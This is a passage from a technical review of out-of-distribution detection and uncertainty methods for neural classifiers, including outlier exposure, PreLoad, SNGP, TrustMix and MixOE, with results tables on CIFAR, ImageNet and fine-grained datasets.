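| Newsgroup messages | 82.7% | 97.7% |
| Film reviews | 61.6% | 89.3% |

These gains are far larger than any that the five regularisers produced on unseen classes. The outliers did not have to resemble the test data. A house-number classifier trained with web photographs as outliers learned to detect emojis and letters from street signs as outliers too. Variety mattered more than quantity. Using 50,000 outliers worked almost as well as using the full collection, but detection hardly improved when the outliers for a CIFAR-100 classifier came only from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.

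Hendrycks and colleagues chose the weight of the outlier term so that accuracy barely changed. In Lee and Cheon's experiment, outlier exposure lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 by one percentage point.

Outlier training can also fail badly. Chun and colleagues included two versions in their comparison on CIFAR-100. One used images from a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained to produce realistic artificial images, and the other used SVHN.

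| Training method | Test error | ECE | Detection error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 16.45% | 8.00% | 18.05% |
| Outliers from a GAN | 34.78% | 38.22% | 33.35% |
| Outliers from SVHN | 38.80% | 46.37% | 43.53% |

Both versions more than doubled the test error and made detection, which they were meant to improve, much worse. A network that is wrong on 34.78% of images can be overconfident by at most 34.78 points on average, yet the ECE is 38.22%. The network must therefore have been underconfident on some familiar images, and the same reasoning applies to the SVHN version. Apparently, training the network to give even predictions on outliers also made its predictions on the known classes more even. This is plausible for GAN images that resemble CIFAR photographs, but harder to explain for SVHN's house numbers.

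Chun and colleagues note that such methods had worked on simpler datasets but conclude that they are not effective on CIFAR-100. That conclusion is too strong, because Hendrycks and colleagues gained almost 15 points on CIFAR-100 with varied real images. They too found that GAN images helped much less. On CIFAR-10, GAN images raised AUROC from 88.1% to 89.6%, and further training with real outliers raised it to 97.2%.

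Training on varied outliers doesn't improve the detection of every kind of unfamiliar input. In *Mixture Outlier Exposure*, Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on most of the species or models in collections of birds, butterflies, cars and aircraft, and held out the rest as unseen classes. They set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar images and measured the share of unfamiliar images the network rejected. Compared with standard training, outlier exposure raised the bird classifier's rejection rate for cars, butterflies and aircraft by 29 percentage points, but lowered its rate for unseen bird species by one point. It also did slightly worse on unseen classes in the other three collections. In the network's internal representation, the outliers surrounded the cars and butterflies, but many of the unseen birds lay among the known ones. Outlier exposure also reduced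 accuracy by 0.3 points on average.

### Pseudo-inputs in low-density regions

When no suitable outliers exist, one can construct them from an estimate of where the data lie. Segonne and colleagues fit a density model to the training inputs, then move real inputs step by step in the direction that most reduces the estimated density. They train the predicted uncertainty at the resulting pseudo-inputs towards a chosen high level. Unlike random noise, this procedure is designed to move inputs away from the data, so few should land among real examples.

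Segonne and colleagues also train the mean before the uncertainty, so that the pseudo-inputs cannot distort the mean as they do with an NCP. This makes the model somewhat too cautious. The method gave the outcomes the highest probability on only two of the 24 regression problems, which they accept for the sake of safer estimates.

The method does not guarantee uncertainty on distant inputs. It assumes that uncertainty imposed close to the data will persist farther out, and that the density estimate is good enough to locate the edge of the data. Segonne and colleagues found that coarse density estimates were usually good enough, but they warn against using the method as a black box.

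### An extra class that dominates far away

Rashid and colleagues change the architecture so that doubt must eventually win. They add one class for unfamiliar inputs and train it on outliers. Let G_j(x) be the activations in the last hidden layer. An ordinary logit is a weighted sum of the G_j(x) plus a constant. The extra class, in a method they call PreLoad, has the logit

z_extra(x) = Σ_j w_j G_j(x)² + b, with every w_j positive

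If the activations grow in proportion to distance, the ordinary logits grow at most linearly, while the extra logit grows with the square of the distance.

They prove two results about what happens as an input is multiplied by ever larger numbers. With any network, the probability of an ordinary class cannot approach 1. With a ReLU network that meets a mild condition, the probability of the extra class does approach 1 in almost every direction. The first result is weak, because a limit of 99.9% for an ordinary class would satisfy it. The second is the property that Hein and colleagues wanted for neural networks but could prove only for RBF networks, except that uncertainty here means a high probability for the extra class instead of equal probabilities for all classes.

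Neither result establishes how far from the data the extra class becomes the most probable. In the earlier one-dimensional example, label smoothing produced a logit gap of 2.94x between the two classes. Suppose class B has logit 1.47x, the other class has logit −1.47x, and an extra class has logit 0.1x² − 3. The confidence in class B is 94% at the training point x = 1 and rises to 99.95% at x = 10, where the extra class's logit is still smaller than class B's. The extra class becomes the most probable at about x = 16.5, and its probability reaches 99.95% at x = 20. The crossover point depends on training, and hence on the outliers.

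The table shows the percentage of unfamiliar inputs that pass when the threshold lets 95% of familiar images through. Distant noise has pixel values multiplied by 10,000. The plain extra class has an ordinary logit.

| Training data and test inputs | Standard | Outlier exposure | Plain extra class | PreLoad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, distant noise | 100% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, six other image sets | 51.1% | 11.7% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
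| CIFAR-100, distant noise | 100% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100, six other image sets | 77.2% | 60.2% | 27.5% | 25.9% |

Outlier exposure helped a lot on images with normal pixel values and not at all on distant noise. In a two-dimensional example, the trained model's confidence fell just outside the data and then rose again farther out. PreLoad detected all the distant noise but did about as well as the plain extra class on the other images. The squares thus provide the guarantee far from the data, while training on outliers provides most of the benefit on images with normal pixel values. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, outlier exposure was better calibrated than PreLoad.

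### Distance-aware layers

The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) can be trained without outliers. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduced it as two changes to an ordinary network. The first replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a prediction method whose uncertainty increases away from its training examples. This layer multiplies the hidden representation by fixed random weights, takes the cosines of the results and combines them using learned weights. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so the logits can't grow without limit, as they can in a ReLU network. According to *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), the variance at a new input is proportional to the input's distance from the training points in the hidden representation.

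That distance is useful only if the hidden layers keep unfamiliar inputs away from familiar ones. The second change, spectral normalisation, therefore limits how much each layer's weights can stretch the difference between two inputs. It finds the largest stretch by power iteration, which VAT also uses to find the worst direction. Many networks consist of residual layers, which add a change f(h) to their input h. If f multiplies distances by at most a, with a below 1, two inputs at distance d come out between (1 − a)d and (1 + a)d apart, so the layer cannot merge them.

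The lower limit becomes weak in a deep network because, with a = 0.5, ten layers could still shrink a distance to 0.1% of its original size. SNGP also assumes that distance between inputs reflects how unfamiliar they are, but in pixel distance a daytime photograph of a cat may be closer to a photograph of a bicycle than to one of a cat at night. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* reports that SNGP kept the accuracy of an ordinary network and improved both calibration and OOD detection. SNGP needs only one pass through the network per prediction, plus a little extra computation for the variance.

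### Learning when to fall back

Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026), in *TrustMix*, leave the trained network as it is and blend its prediction with a fallback chosen in advance:

p(y | x) = T(x) · p_network(y | x) + (1 − T(x)) · p_fallback(y | x)

The trust T(x) lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on D(x), a measure of how unusual the input is. Here D is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an internal representation lies from those of the training data, relative to the spread of the data in each direction. A tiny network with only positive weights converts D into T, so trust never rises as D rises, and it tends to zero as D grows without limit. For classifiers, the method blends the logits and adds an estimate of their uncertainty, which flattens the probabilities.

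TrustMix uses validation data from the same source as the training data to learn how fast trust should fall as D increases. The network tends to do worse on the more unusual validation examples, and when it does, lowering trust at large D reduces the validation loss. Ziomek and colleagues found that removing the most unusual examples usually hurt performance on shifted data much more than removing the same number at random. The method therefore assumes that the link between distance and reliability within the data continues outside it. Across their tasks, the rank correlation between D and the network's loss was always positive but ranged from 0.08 to 0.49.

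In one test, the training inputs filled a ten-dimensional cube and the test inputs filled a cube twice as wide, so only about one test input in a thousand lay inside the training range. The negative log-likelihood was 18.99 for the ordinary network, 2.22 when it averaged over dropout, and 1.44 with TrustMix. The best possible value was 1.39. On corrupted photographs of faces, TrustMix reduced the loss from 8.36 to 1.57.

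For classifiers, the gains were mainly in calibration. The table gives the ECE for a convolutional network on CIFAR-100 and a vision transformer on ImageNet. "Corrupted" means corrupted at the highest severity.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, corrupted | ImageNet | ImageNet, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 6.3% | 28.8% | 5.8% | 2.8% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.1% | 22.5% | 3.4% | 10.1% |
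| TrustMix | 3.3% | 19.2% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, the difference between TrustMix and temperature scaling was within the variation between runs. On ImageNet, temperature scaling made calibration much worse on corrupted images, while TrustMix kept it good on both clean and corrupted images.

TrustMix guarantees that predictions approach the fallback as D grows, but not that the fallback is right or that D grows for every kind of unfamiliar input. By default, the fallback reproduces the average and spread of the network's predictions on its training data. A network that ends in layer normalisation has bounded representations, so a distance computed from them is also bounded, and trust may never get close to zero.

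### Combining them with the regularisers

Hafner and colleagues call the five regularisers "orthogonal" to NCPs, which implies that one could use both. Their aims differ, but their training targets can still conflict. If one applies input noise and an NCP with equal weight to the same perturbed inputs, the input noise favours a narrow prediction and the NCP favours a wide one. By the formulas above, the best compromise adds only half of σ_y² to the variance. VAT penalises any change in the prediction within its radius, including the loss of confidence that an NCP is meant to produce. Combining either regulariser with an NCP makes sense only if the regulariser acts closer to the data than the NCP does.

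Few studies have directly tested combining these methods with training for uncertainty outside the data. In the clearest test, Zhang and colleagues trained bird, butterfly, car and aircraft classifiers with both mixup and outlier exposure. Accuracy fell by up to 10%. The rejection rate was up to 10% worse than with standard training for very different images, and up to 20% worse for unseen classes of the same kind. They attribute this to manifold intrusion, in which a blend of two birds and an unrelated web photograph can have similar internal representations but conflicting targets. The blend's target gives two species all the probability, while the photograph's target divides it among all 200 known species.

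Their own method, MixOE, removes the conflict by blending familiar images with outliers. If the familiar image has weight λ, the target is

λ · one-hot label + (1 − λ) · even spread over the classes

so the intended confidence declines smoothly from a known bird to an unrelated photograph. The next table shows how much each method changed the rejection rate compared with standard training, in percentage points. MixOE here pastes images together as CutMix does.

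| Data | Outlier exposure, very different images | Outlier exposure, unseen classes of the same kind | MixOE, very different images | MixOE, unseen classes of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | +27.6 | −1.3 | +28.0 | +8.0 |
| Cars | +12.5 | −3.6 | +12.5 | +12.8 |
| Butterflies | +4.9 | −1.8 | +5.4 | +7.4 |
| Birds | +29.3 | −1.0 | +23.2 | +4.3 |

MixOE also raised accuracy by an average of 1.1 points. Blending familiar images only with each other and keeping the ordinary loss, as RegMixup does, helped somewhat with unseen classes of the same kind but rarely with very different images.

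Shinohara, Fukuda and Aizawa (2025), in *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection*, added a term to MixOE that keeps the logits for a blended image close to the same blend of the original images' logits. On birds, with a = 1, this raised AUROC from 99.3% to 99.8% but lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 79.6%. On aircraft it slightly improved both. These detection results are hard to compare with the earlier ones because the tests almost certainly differed in difficulty. Plain MixOE rejected 96.5% of unfamiliar images in their bird test, compared with about 27% of unseen bird species in Zhang and colleagues' test.

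PreLoad and TrustMix should be easier to combine with the regularisers. PreLoad's guarantee follows from the form of its logits, so it holds for any training loss, and one can add TrustMix to a network after any kind of training. But both rely on the network's internal representations, which depend on how it was trained. Label smoothing, for instance, packs each class more tightly, so the distances TrustMix uses to learn when to fall back could vary less.
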